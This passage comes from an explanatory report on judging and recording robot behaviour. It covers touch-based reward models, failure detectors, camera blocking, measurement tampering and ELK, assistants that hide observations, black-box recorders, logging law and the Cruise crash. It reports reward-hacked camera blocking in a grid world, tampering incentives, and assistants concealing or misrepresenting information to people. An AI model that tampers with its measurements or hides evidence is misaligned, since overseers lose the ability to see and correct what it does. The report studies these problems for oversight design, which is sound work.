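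In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to estimate progress from touch alone, using successful and failed attempts. The target score at time t was t/T for a successful attempt of length T and always zero for a failed one. They also reversed parts of successful recordings to teach the model that progress can be lost.

They compared it with a similar model that read video. In one successful gear assembly, the video model's score rose quickly and then levelled off when the gripper reached the gear, while the touch model's score kept rising until the task was complete. The touch model also worked better when objects were in new positions. In those positions, the gap between the video model's average scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, even though it had been trained on several other positions.

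Adding the touch score to the existing reward raised success from 34% to 56% on a simulated nut-threading task and from 37% to 97% on picking up a real cube. In the real-robot experiment, people still labelled whether each attempt had succeeded, so the touch score supplemented their labels. The model must also be retrained for each kind of task.

This touch model may miss excessive force. Before scoring an attempt, it divides the readings by the largest one, which helps it generalise across objects but removes information about how hard the robot pressed. A gentle grip and a crushing one could get the same score if their readings rose and fell in the same pattern. A developer who wanted to penalise excessive force would have to keep the original values.

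*Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026) compared failure detection with and without internal sensors. A robot took a cup from a person, put it down and later returned it. The detector learned to reconstruct data from normal attempts and flagged large reconstruction errors as possible failures. Adding joint torques and gripper positions to the video improved detection. In one failure, the robot reached the limits of its joints, and the strain showed more clearly in the combined data than in the video alone.

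This is direct evidence that internal sensors can help a judge, but it comes from only 16 failures. The researchers also set the alarm threshold for each video to whichever value worked best on that video, which a monitor in use could not do.

Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee (2025), in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts*, combined a camera-based detector with one that tracks forces and the robot's position. The second detector learns from successful demonstrations what readings to expect. It measures how far a new reading is from the expected value, allowing for normal variation, and raises an alarm when

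D / D_max > 1,

where D is that distance and D_max is the largest distance seen in comparable parts of the demonstrations. The system uses the verdict of whichever detector is more confident. The combination reduced detection delay by 60% compared with the individual detectors. Since the two detectors also work in different ways, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the force readings themselves.

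### Signals inside the policy

A policy's neural network computes long lists of numbers, called features, between receiving its observations and choosing an action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small detector to recognise patterns in these features that tend to accompany failure. Each training attempt is labelled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

One version of the detector calculates the failure score at time t as

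s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e_t is the list of features at time t, g is a small neural network, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. The score can only rise, and it rises faster when the features resemble those of failed attempts.

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over time:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t.

Here μ_t is the typical score of successful attempts at that point, and h_t is a safety margin. A procedure called conformal prediction sets the margin from a separate group of successful attempts. If the developer accepts false alarms in 5% of successes, the margin is wide enough for at least 95% of new successes to stay below the threshold throughout the attempt. This guarantee holds only if the new attempts resemble the ones used to set the margin. On unfamiliar tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five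 test settings.

The developers tested the detector on tasks that were absent from its training data. In simulation, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks at a time. No method scored above 0.64 on the held-out tasks, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The developers suggest that failures in the real tasks were too varied to share a clear pattern. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision, but at this accuracy it is better suited to prompting a closer look than to deciding whether a task succeeded.

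Liang and colleagues note that such monitors can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but that developers must refit them for each policy. The features have meaning only within the network that produces them, so a pattern that indicates trouble in one policy may mean nothing in another. The *SAFE* developers had to train separate detectors even for two versions of the same model that controlled different robots. Further training can also change a policy's features, so a developer would need to recheck the detector after an update and perhaps collect new labelled failures. Navasardyan and colleagues report that even with the same policy, such detectors become less accurate when the lighting, objects or instruction wording changes.

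The policies in these tests received camera images, an instruction and the robot's own state, so their features can help when information in those inputs is misinterpreted, but not when the inputs lack the information.

### Why touch rarely shows the right object

A touch sensor detects contact only on the surface it covers. In *RT²C* (2026), a robot hand pressed a container's latch with the middle section of a finger, but its touch sensors were on the fingertips. The policy had no touch signal to check the latch, and the hand moved away with the latch still open.

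Even a good contact signal may not identify the object. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, pulling the upper drawer would probably have produced much the same contact signal as pulling the middle one. Joint angles could distinguish them, but only if the system had the cabinet's position. The touch reward model by Wu and colleagues worked on cans after training only on boxes. This generalization is useful for training, but it also suggests the score might stay high if the robot picked up a can when asked for a box.

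Touch and sound can help when the instruction depends on a property that cameras cannot see. *TacO* (2026) found that vision alone could not distinguish light objects from heavy ones. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, a robot shook an opaque bottle, listened to the rattle to classify the contents, and succeeded 88% of the time. But adding touch or sound does not guarantee a better choice. With touch, GPT-6 Astra's success at judging hardness rose from 70% to 90%, while its success at selecting an empty can fell from 70% to 50%. Each change was a difference of two attempts.

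A judge could use a camera to check that the robot chose the right cup and drawer, and force and joint readings to check that the drawer closed fully without a hard impact.

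## Can a robot affect the sensors that judge it?

A robot can affect the sensors that judge it because it moves through the space they observe. Its arm can block a camera's view of a cup, and a camera on its wrist moves with the arm. The consequences for oversight depend on why the view changes.

| Case | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental blocking | The robot blocks a view while doing its task | Common on physical robots |
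| Rewarded blocking | Training makes blocking more frequent because blocked attempts score well | A simulated robot hand and a toy grid world |
| Deliberate tampering | A system predicts how an action will change the measurement and selects the action for that reason | Arguments, and text datasets in which researchers wrote the tampering themselves |

Measurement tampering is behaviour that makes the measurements look good without producing the result they should reflect. The term describes what a system does, so blocking a camera can count as tampering if it earns reward, even if the robot's policy has no model of the camera.

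### Blocking that training rewards

Accidental blocking is easy to find on physical robots. In the real recordings that Tan and colleagues used, a hand sometimes covered the block it was stacking. Blocking the view loses evidence, but it misleads training only if the blocked attempts score better than the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues tested this rule on robots that chose the wrong object, and the same check should work for blocked views. Before training, a developer can label the attempts in which the arm hides the object and compare their average score with that of the attempts they could replace, such as failures in plain view. If the blocked attempts score higher, training will probably make blocking more common.

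The best-known example of a robot being rewarded for blocking the view is a simulated robot hand from 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behavior to evaluators watching from a single perspective. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues provide related evidence from a physical arm, but there the reward model misread an unobstructed view.

Camera Dropbox, a grid world from *MONA* (2025), isolates the effect. A camera monitors an agent on a four-by-four board as it does a delivery task that should earn a reward once. If the agent first puts a box in front of the camera, it escapes a penalty and can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's released data that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%.

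Blocking the camera takes effort now and pays off later, so an agent learns it only if training gives early actions credit for later rewards. The method in *MONA* removes that credit. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer judges whether an action seems a sensible step towards the goal, so the foresight comes from the overseer instead of the training algorithm. Moving a box in front of the camera brings no immediate reward, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it. With this method, the agent never exploited the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

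The approval in that test was ideal because the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task properly. When Heath used learned models of approval instead, the agent still didn't exploit the camera, but in the best run it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original test, so the agent may have learned too little to exploit the camera or do the task.

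The method doesn't help when the agent can gain the undeserved reward in a single step, and one step of a robot arm could include a whole reach across the camera's lens. The steps would have to be short enough for the overseer to judge each one. The approval also has to come from the overseer's own view of the plan. In another of the paper's tasks, the researchers based approval on what happened after each action, and the agent learned to exploit that too. Approval calculated from a robot's final camera image would probably have the same weakness.

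### Choosing actions for their effect on the measurement

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that the program receives. Sensors belong to the second kind. The paper writes an observation as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t stands for the facts that matter to the task and Θ_t for everything that determines how those facts appear in the sensor data. Some variation in Θ_t is normal, since a robot has to turn its head. Tampering means pushing Θ_t outside the range that the designers intended. Putting a picture in front of a camera therefore counts, even though the camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it.

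In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for each diamond that its camera shows in a goal area. It can also pick up small diamond pictures that stick to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with these pictures and walking to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises its observed reward. They draw diagrams of cause and effect to find where such goals could arise. A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, so they conclude only that an ordinary learning agent may have an incentive to tamper. Most of their examples are hypothetical, and they judged that the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

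One result is that giving the judge a separate camera strengthens the robot's net incentive to tamper, which complicates the case for doing so. If the robot and the judge share a camera, the robot has a reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information to act. It loses nothing by blocking a camera that only the judge uses.

A possible remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest image. An agent that has stuck pictures to its lens still benefits from tracking the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off. But the reward program then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

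*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates that difficulty with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. A predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts the video the camera would record. The system carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake could have the same predicted video as one that protects it.

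To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent what happens to the diamond and the camera. The question is how to train another component, a reporter, to reveal this. People can provide correct answers only for simple plans they understand. A reporter that translates the predictor's representation into words would match all those answers, but so would one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers only when the video would mislead people, and the training data contain no reliable answers for such cases.

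Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training that depends only on how a system behaves cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not estimate how often such training would produce a dishonest system, and it does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings. One such idea, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is to find the normal reason why the predicted images show a diamond, then test whether the same reason explains a new prediction.

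The problem can arise even when a person receives every sensor reading. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams camera images and laser distance measurements to someone who cannot interpret the laser data. The drone's software may then estimate the shapes around it much better than the person can. Another sensor would not necessarily fix this, because the difficulty lies in interpreting the data.

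*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond story into a test for language models. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs that may remove a "diamond" from a list, followed by three checks on whether it is still there. In 5,000 trusted examples, the checks are always right. In 10% of another 20,000 untrusted examples, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. A detector has to tell these cases from real successes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted examples. The paper's detectors beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

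The researchers put the tampering into the data by hand, so the benchmark tests detection and doesn't show that a system would learn to tamper. None of the work on deliberate tampering described here involved a physical robot.

### When an assistant with the same goals shows people less

An AI assistant can hide information even when its goals are good. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study a person and an AI assistant who receive the same reward. At first, only the person knows what earns that reward, and each may observe things the other cannot.

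An action interferes with observation if another available action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense. For example, a robot arm that blocks a camera's view while reaching for a cup interferes if an equally good path would have left the view clear, but not if it has to cross the view to reach the cup.

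An optimal assistant may still interfere under three conditions. One is that it has private information it cannot pass on in any other way. In the paper's example, a person chooses from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. It helps by removing the incompatible versions from the list. Similarly, a robot that has felt a crack in a cup could move that cup out of sight so that the person picks a sound one.

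An assistant may also have an incentive to mislead a person in order to learn what they prefer. Suppose someone cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processing and only slightly about the brand of its main processor. If neither of the two available computers is built for graphics and the assistant displays both accurately, their choice will reveal only the weaker preference. By making one look like a graphics machine, the assistant learns the stronger preference and can choose better for the person later. This incentive arises when people pick what looks best at the time, and it disappears if they can tell the assistant what they want.

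A robot can also have an incentive to hide information because people make mistakes. In another example, one of two commands is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary says which command is better, while the full manual also gives its value. Suppose the person chooses each command with probability proportional to exp(value), as in the model of human choice used for the 2017 reward model. With the summary, the better command has an expected value of 4, and the person earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1, and the average falls to 3.86. Hiding the value therefore produces a small gain, even though neither side has private information.

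Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with two qualities. The person saw one quality of every product. The assistant saw the other quality for some of the products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the average result. The best number of products to hide rose as the assistant had more private information. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which in effect made the choice for them.

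However, a person who knows the assistant's whole policy, and so knows that it removes only incompatible software, learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. But the person has to know that policy and respond to it perfectly. When the assistant is a large neural network, this is as unrealistic as the fully informed judge that Lang and colleagues considered.

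### Should robots be forbidden to block cameras?

No robot arm could obey a rule against ever blocking a camera, because reaching into a drawer usually hides part of the drawer from view. A rule against interfering actions is more practical because it forbids blocking the view only when an equally good action would leave it clear. Interference can still be too broad a basis for a rule. Under the definition for whole policies, a robot that knows a door is locked can interfere by not trying the handle, because trying it would show the person that the door is locked. Few people would want a robot to try every locked door just to show them that it is locked.

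Banning interfering actions doesn't have to make an assistant less useful. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, or can send the person unlimited messages, at least one optimal pair of policies avoids such actions. For example, a robot that can tell the person about a cracked cup doesn't need to hide the cup. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so a ban would make the assistant somewhat less useful.

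These results also assume that the assistant shares the person's goals, which an overseer usually can't verify. On camera, hiding a cup to help someone choose looks the same as hiding it to conceal damage. It is therefore a better default to forbid avoidable blocking and give the robot a way to report what it knows than to let it decide what people should see. Where some filtering is useful, Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems disclose it and let users override it.

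### Cameras that the robot moves

Such a rule is harder to apply to a wrist camera, because the policy changes the camera's view whenever it moves the arm. Some robots also have a camera on a separate arm, which they can move to look around an obstacle while keeping their hands still.

In *Recovering the View*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with a benchmark called BAVO-Bench. A simulated robot with two working arms had to complete tasks such as putting an object in a drawer, and its only images came from one movable camera. During an attempt, the simulator placed an obstacle between the camera and something the robot needed to see. The robot could recover the view only by moving the camera.

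To measure recovery, the researchers first calculate visibility:

V = visible pixels of the target with the obstacle / visible pixels without it.

The visibility gain is the average of

V(actual camera position) − V(camera left where it was).

Both terms use the same positions of the robot and objects at each moment, so the gain reflects only the camera's movement. The policies learned from demonstrations in which obstacles appeared at fixed stages of the task. The researchers then tested the policies both with obstacles at those stages and with more frequent obstacles at unexpected times.

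| Policy | Success, expected obstacles | Success, unexpected obstacles | Visibility gain, unexpected obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 24.7% | 15.7% | 19.1% |
| π0.5 | 42.0% | 4.0% | 34.4% |
| ManiFlow | 60.7% | 15.0% | 28.6% |
| A-FAR, the researchers' own | 69.7% | 20.3% | 34.8% |

Policies that recovered the view could still fail the task. When obstacles appeared unexpectedly, A-FAR and π0.5 recovered almost the same amount of the view, but π0.5 completed only 4% of attempts. No policy stacked the blocks under these conditions, though all of them regained part of the view.

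The team also tested a physical robot while people blocked its camera. A-FAR succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts across three tasks, compared with 13 of 30 for the best alternative. This is direct evidence that a physical robot can restore a blocked view, but there were only ten attempts per task, and no overseer or reward model judged the footage.

A robot that can move its camera could also hide evidence from a reward model that scores the images. In the benchmark, human demonstrators moved the camera to recover the view, and the policies learned to imitate them. Training on scores from that camera would instead favour whatever views scored best. The benchmark's measure, visibility gain, could help detect this problem in simulation, since a negative value would mean that moving the camera had hidden the target. But the target would have to be what the judge needs to see, such as whether the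 drawer is closed, which may differ from what the robot needs to see.

When the robot and the judge share a camera, the robot has some reason to keep a useful view, as Everitt and colleagues point out. That reason weakens at the end of an attempt, when the robot has finished acting but the judge still has to check the result.

### Protecting the evidence

A fixed camera outside the robot's reach gives the judge a viewpoint that the policy doesn't control. The robot can't move the camera or cover its lens, but it can still block the line of sight. Since the robot may have no use for this camera's images, the training system has to give it a reason to keep the view clear, for example by withholding full reward until the camera has the view needed to judge the task.

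Using different kinds of sensors adds protection because one event is less likely to affect them all. When an arm hides a cup from a camera, the joint and force sensors can still take readings. Suppose each of two sensors misses a dropped cup 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it 1% of the time. If the same arm position causes both misses, that figure can be as high as 10%. Training may make that position more common, so an estimate of the joint miss rate made before training can be too low afterwards.

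Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it is sensible to use many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because sufficiently sophisticated plans might get past them all. They also think it is dangerous and unstable to need to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI system. Their argument is about the worst case and is not a reason to omit a force sensor from a kitchen robot.

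Checking whether each sensor is working also helps. Software can flag an image that is dark, frozen or mostly covered, and it can compare one sensor with another. If the joint angles change but the wrist camera's image does not, something is probably wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather-reporting system whose jammed wind gauge always shows "no wind". If its developers check its answers against another station, the system does best by disregarding the gauge, but it would do best by repeating the error if they checked only against that same gauge.

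When a check fails, the training system can treat the reward as missing, but discarding those attempts may not be enough. If training penalises visible failures and ignores attempts in which the view was blocked, the policy can still drift towards blocking the view as visible failures become rarer. Developers can watch for this by measuring how often each view is blocked during training. If the rate rises steadily, they have reason to inspect the robot's behaviour, even if its average reward is improving.

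## What should a robot record for later investigation?

A robot should record its sensor readings, its policy's commands, its joint movements and who was in control, all timestamped by one clock. It also has to keep these records until someone is likely to have noticed a problem. This is often harder than making the records, because many recorders save data only when an alarm fires.

### What an investigator needs

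*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes investigating robot accidents as rigorously as air and rail accidents. Investigators in those fields ask what happened, why it happened and what would prevent it from happening again. If someone tells a robot arm to put a cup in the middle drawer and the owner later finds the cup broken, an investigator would ask the same questions.

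| Record | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Camera, touch and force data with synchronised times | Did the cup hit the drawer before it slipped from the fingers, or afterwards? |
| Commands to the joints and the joints' measured positions | Did the policy order the jerk that broke the cup, or did a motor misbehave? |
| Policy version and instruction | Did the robot misunderstand the request, and would its current software do the same? |
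| Alarms and the responses to them | Did the robot register the impact and carry on? |
| Who was in control, and when that changed | Was a person steering the arm remotely when the cup broke? |

Synchronising the sensors' clocks matters because the order of events often shows the cause. If each clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction, an investigator can't put two events from different sensors in order unless their recorded times differ by more than 100 milliseconds, long enough for an arm moving at half a metre per second to travel 5 cm.

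A robot should record which version of its policy was running, so that investigators can rerun a decision by giving the recorded observations to the same network and comparing its commands with those in the log. This works only if the robot saved the observations as the policy received them, including any cropping or missing frames. Some policies, including those in the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, start from random noise, so the robot must also record that noise or the random seed that generated it.

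The log should include the score behind each alarm decision and the threshold at the time, including for any monitor that reads the policy's internal features. If the log lists only the alarms that fired, an investigator cannot tell whether a monitor that raised no alarm scored just below its threshold or someone had switched it off.

### Continuous recording or a rolling buffer

Suppose the arm has three cameras, each producing 5 megabits of video a second. Together they fill

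3 × 5 megabits × 3,600 seconds / 8 bits per byte = 6,750 megabytes,

or 6.75 gigabytes an hour. Thirty joint readings, such as position, speed and torque for ten joints, take far less. At 4 bytes a reading and 1,000 readings a second, they fill 30 × 4 × 1,000 × 3,600 bytes, or about 0.43 gigabytes an hour.

| | One hour | Eight-hour day | Thirty such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cameras | 6.75 GB | 54 GB | 1,620 GB |
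| Joint readings | 0.43 GB | 3.5 GB | 104 GB |
| Total | 7.18 GB | 57.5 GB | 1,724 GB |

A month of one robot's recordings fits on a two-terabyte drive, so it can record continuously at modest cost. A fleet of a thousand would produce about 1.7 petabytes a month. Each robot would need a steady connection of about 16 megabits a second to send its data elsewhere as it works.

A rolling buffer needs much less space. The robot keeps only the latest data in temporary memory, continually overwriting the oldest, and saves a copy when an alarm fires. If it saves the 30 seconds before the alarm and the 30 seconds after, each alarm takes about 120 megabytes. Ten alarms a day would fill 1.2 gigabytes instead of 57.5.

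But if no alarm fires, the robot overwrites the evidence. Suppose the alarm responds to large forces at the wrist, and the cup tips over gently and cracks after the drawer closes. By the time the owner opens the drawer the next morning, the robot has overwritten its record of the cup. A five-minute buffer would still be too short, because the buffer has to cover the whole delay between the failure and its discovery.

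An invented case in Winfield and colleagues' 2020 framework shows what a longer log can add. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her assistance robot fails to call for help. The robot's log contains no trace of the fall, so a buffer that saved data only when the robot detected a fall would have saved nothing. But the log covers 24 hours and includes repeated losses of the connection to the home's sensors, along with the robot's spoken requests for help with that fault. The fictional investigators use these records to work out why the robot raised no alarm.

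A buffer also gives developers a biased sample. They see only the failures that their alarms detect, so they cannot use the saved clips to estimate how many failures the alarms missed. Saving a random sample of ordinary attempts would help them do this. If reviewers found failures without alarms in 3 of 600 randomly chosen attempts, they could estimate the rate of such failures at 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.5%.

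Another compromise is to keep different data for different periods. Thirty days of joint readings and three days of video would take about 266 gigabytes, less than a sixth of the space needed to keep both for the full month. The owner would have three days to notice the broken cup and preserve the video. After that, the joint readings could still show when the arm reached into the drawer and how hard its motors were working. Deleting video sooner also limits how much of the household's life the robot stores.

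Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while car recorders may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield and colleagues. Thirty seconds can be enough for a car crash because the crash triggers the recording and people usually notice it at once. It may not be enough for damage inside a closed drawer, which wouldn't trigger a recording and which people usually wouldn't notice right away.

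### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that would record a robot's internal reasoning as well as its other data. The paper left open what exactly to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect privacy.

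*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number of operational records in the box and the dates they cover. The operational records can contain commanded and actual motor positions, sensor readings, sound, camera images, typed commands, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

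Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. However, the recorder stores whatever the robot sends, including a false "cup held" entry. Each record carries a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. This can reveal accidental corruption, but someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

The draft suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. Those rates may suit a slow-moving companion robot, but they are too low for an arm that handles cups. A slip lasting a fifth of a second has a one-in-ten chance of coinciding with a sensor record and a one-in-fifty chance of coinciding with an image. Every field in the operational records is optional except those for times and bookkeeping, so a manufacturer could follow the format and still store very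 little evidence. The draft also has no dedicated field for the version of a learned policy, though manufacturers can add their own fields.

Robohub describes how the researchers built model recorders for two small robots. They then staged three investigations in a project called RoboTIPS. In July 2022, volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot. Two investigators questioned them and read the robot's logs, and RoboTIPS reports that they correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, another team found the cause in a fictional case where a software virus had changed the behaviour of a child's robot dog.

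The 2024 trial is the most informative because part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged warehouse accident involving a powered suit that helps its wearer lift boxes. The recorder was designed to store 12 values a second. Six were to be muscle sensor readings and the decisions based on them, and the other six were to be the position, torque and temperature of the suit's elbows. A fault on the day kept the muscle readings from reaching the recorder.

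The investigators had to explain two events. In the first, the wearer argued with a co-worker, who fell and said the wearer had pushed him. The log showed no arm movement by the suit at that time, which suggested the wearer had not pushed him, but without the muscle readings the investigators could not be confident. In the second, which happened later, the wearer fell while lifting a box. Every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment, and the investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power.

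The investigators did not know the scenario beforehand, which makes their success more convincing. But the published accounts describe no comparison with investigators who lacked the recorder, so the trials cannot show how much it added to the witnesses' statements. The missing muscle data also show that a recorder needs to check its own inputs. The investigators recommended, among other things, an alarm to tell the wearer when the muscle sensors have failed.

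### What the law requires in late 2026

Road vehicles have the most detailed recording rules. Several rules that could apply to other robots do not take effect until 2027 or later.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 160 | Crash data from cars and vans | In force |
| UN Regulation No 185 | Data storage in automated vehicles | Not yet in force, expected in January 2027 |
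| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Event logs from high-risk AI systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Records of safety software and its decisions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

*UN Regulation No 160* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2021) sets rules for event data recorders, which EU law has required in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The recorder continuously overwrites old data, but it saves an event if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar restraint fires. It must have room for at least three events, and it locks the most serious ones against overwriting.

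A collision with a pedestrian can easily fall below the speed threshold. If a 1,600 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 30 km/h and carries them along, the car slows by

30 × 70 / (1,600 + 70) ≈ 1.3 km/h.

The regulation therefore adds another trigger, the activation of a safety device meant to protect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but it does not require manufacturers to fit such a device. It also leaves out video, sound, location, date and time. Its requirement to record that a sensor has failed would be useful for robots, because it keeps investigators from mistaking a missing reading for a normal one.

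Event recorders show how a vehicle moved but were not designed to show whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of when that system was active. Regulation No 185 will extend such storage to automated driving in general. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the storage system must log the time whenever automated driving starts or stops, the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, or a fallback takes over. It must also save sensor and motion data around events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal from the drafting stage that would require images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it.

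The UN's vehicle forum approved the regulation in June 2026, but it was not yet in force in December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official quoted by CTV News expected it to enter into force in January 2027. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so it does not apply to robot arms or humanoids.

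The regulators have also had trouble choosing triggers. OICA and CLEPA, associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, object in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger recording too often for the vehicle to keep several months of data. A higher threshold would leave more near misses unrecorded. A UN working group was still trying to define near misses in March 2026, and TRL, a British transport research organisation, also lists them as an unsolved problem.

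Article 12 of the AI Act was going to be the main EU rule for robots outside road traffic. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article does not prescribe camera streams or sampling rates.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act applies, and to which products. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, to avoid an overlap between two laws, the amendment moved machinery to the part of the AI Act reserved for products regulated mainly by their own sector's rules. The European Commission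 is supposed to write the technical duties for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation instead, but EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace accidents, describes that step as still pending. That logging duty therefore doesn't apply directly to an ordinary factory or kitchen robot, though it could apply from December 2027 to a robot used for a purpose on the AI Act's own list, such as law enforcement.

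The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and, according to IBF Solutions, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex III requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, available for five years after each upload. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the control system must also allow the safety software's decisions to be recorded, and this data must remain available for a year.

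These duties apply only to software that performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm near a person, so they may not cover the policy that chose the wrong drawer. The records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements. The regulation does not give an injured user a right to them.

On 22 May 2026, a standards committee backed by China's industry ministry launched a platform that assigns each humanoid robot a 29-character code, Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026) reports. The platform covers each robot from development to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*. In eWeek's *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears*, an official says that the code can help trace a robot and establish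 liability after an accident. The code would identify the machine and its maker, but investigators would still need a log to find out what the robot did. China's national standards for humanoids also cover data handling, China Daily (2026) reports, but none of these accounts mentions a requirement to fit a recorder.

### Cruise: a complete video that regulators did not fully see

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

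The engineering consultancy Exponent used the car's data to reconstruct the accident second by second. Three errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). Exponent also found that a side camera had her lower legs in view until the car stopped. The accident was therefore at least partly due to the car's software misinterpreting its sensor data, which investigators could have established only from the stored images and the software's internal estimates.

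The records also mattered in deciding whether Cruise had been open with regulators. The company had a 45-second video that included the dragging. Electrek (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to send the full video, but only part of it went through because of "internet connectivity issues". The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's conduct, found that the company had intended to play the full video at its meetings with regulators. According to Fortune (2024), connection problems interfered at some meetings, and Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud because they wanted the video to "speak for itself".

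California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By Cruise's account, one stated reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise had stored video of the dragging, but officials who saw only part of the video were in much the same position as if recording had stopped early. A written timeline with the video, stating when the car moved again and where the woman was, would have told them about the dragging even if the connection failed.

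### Benavides v. Tesla: data that a company said it could not find

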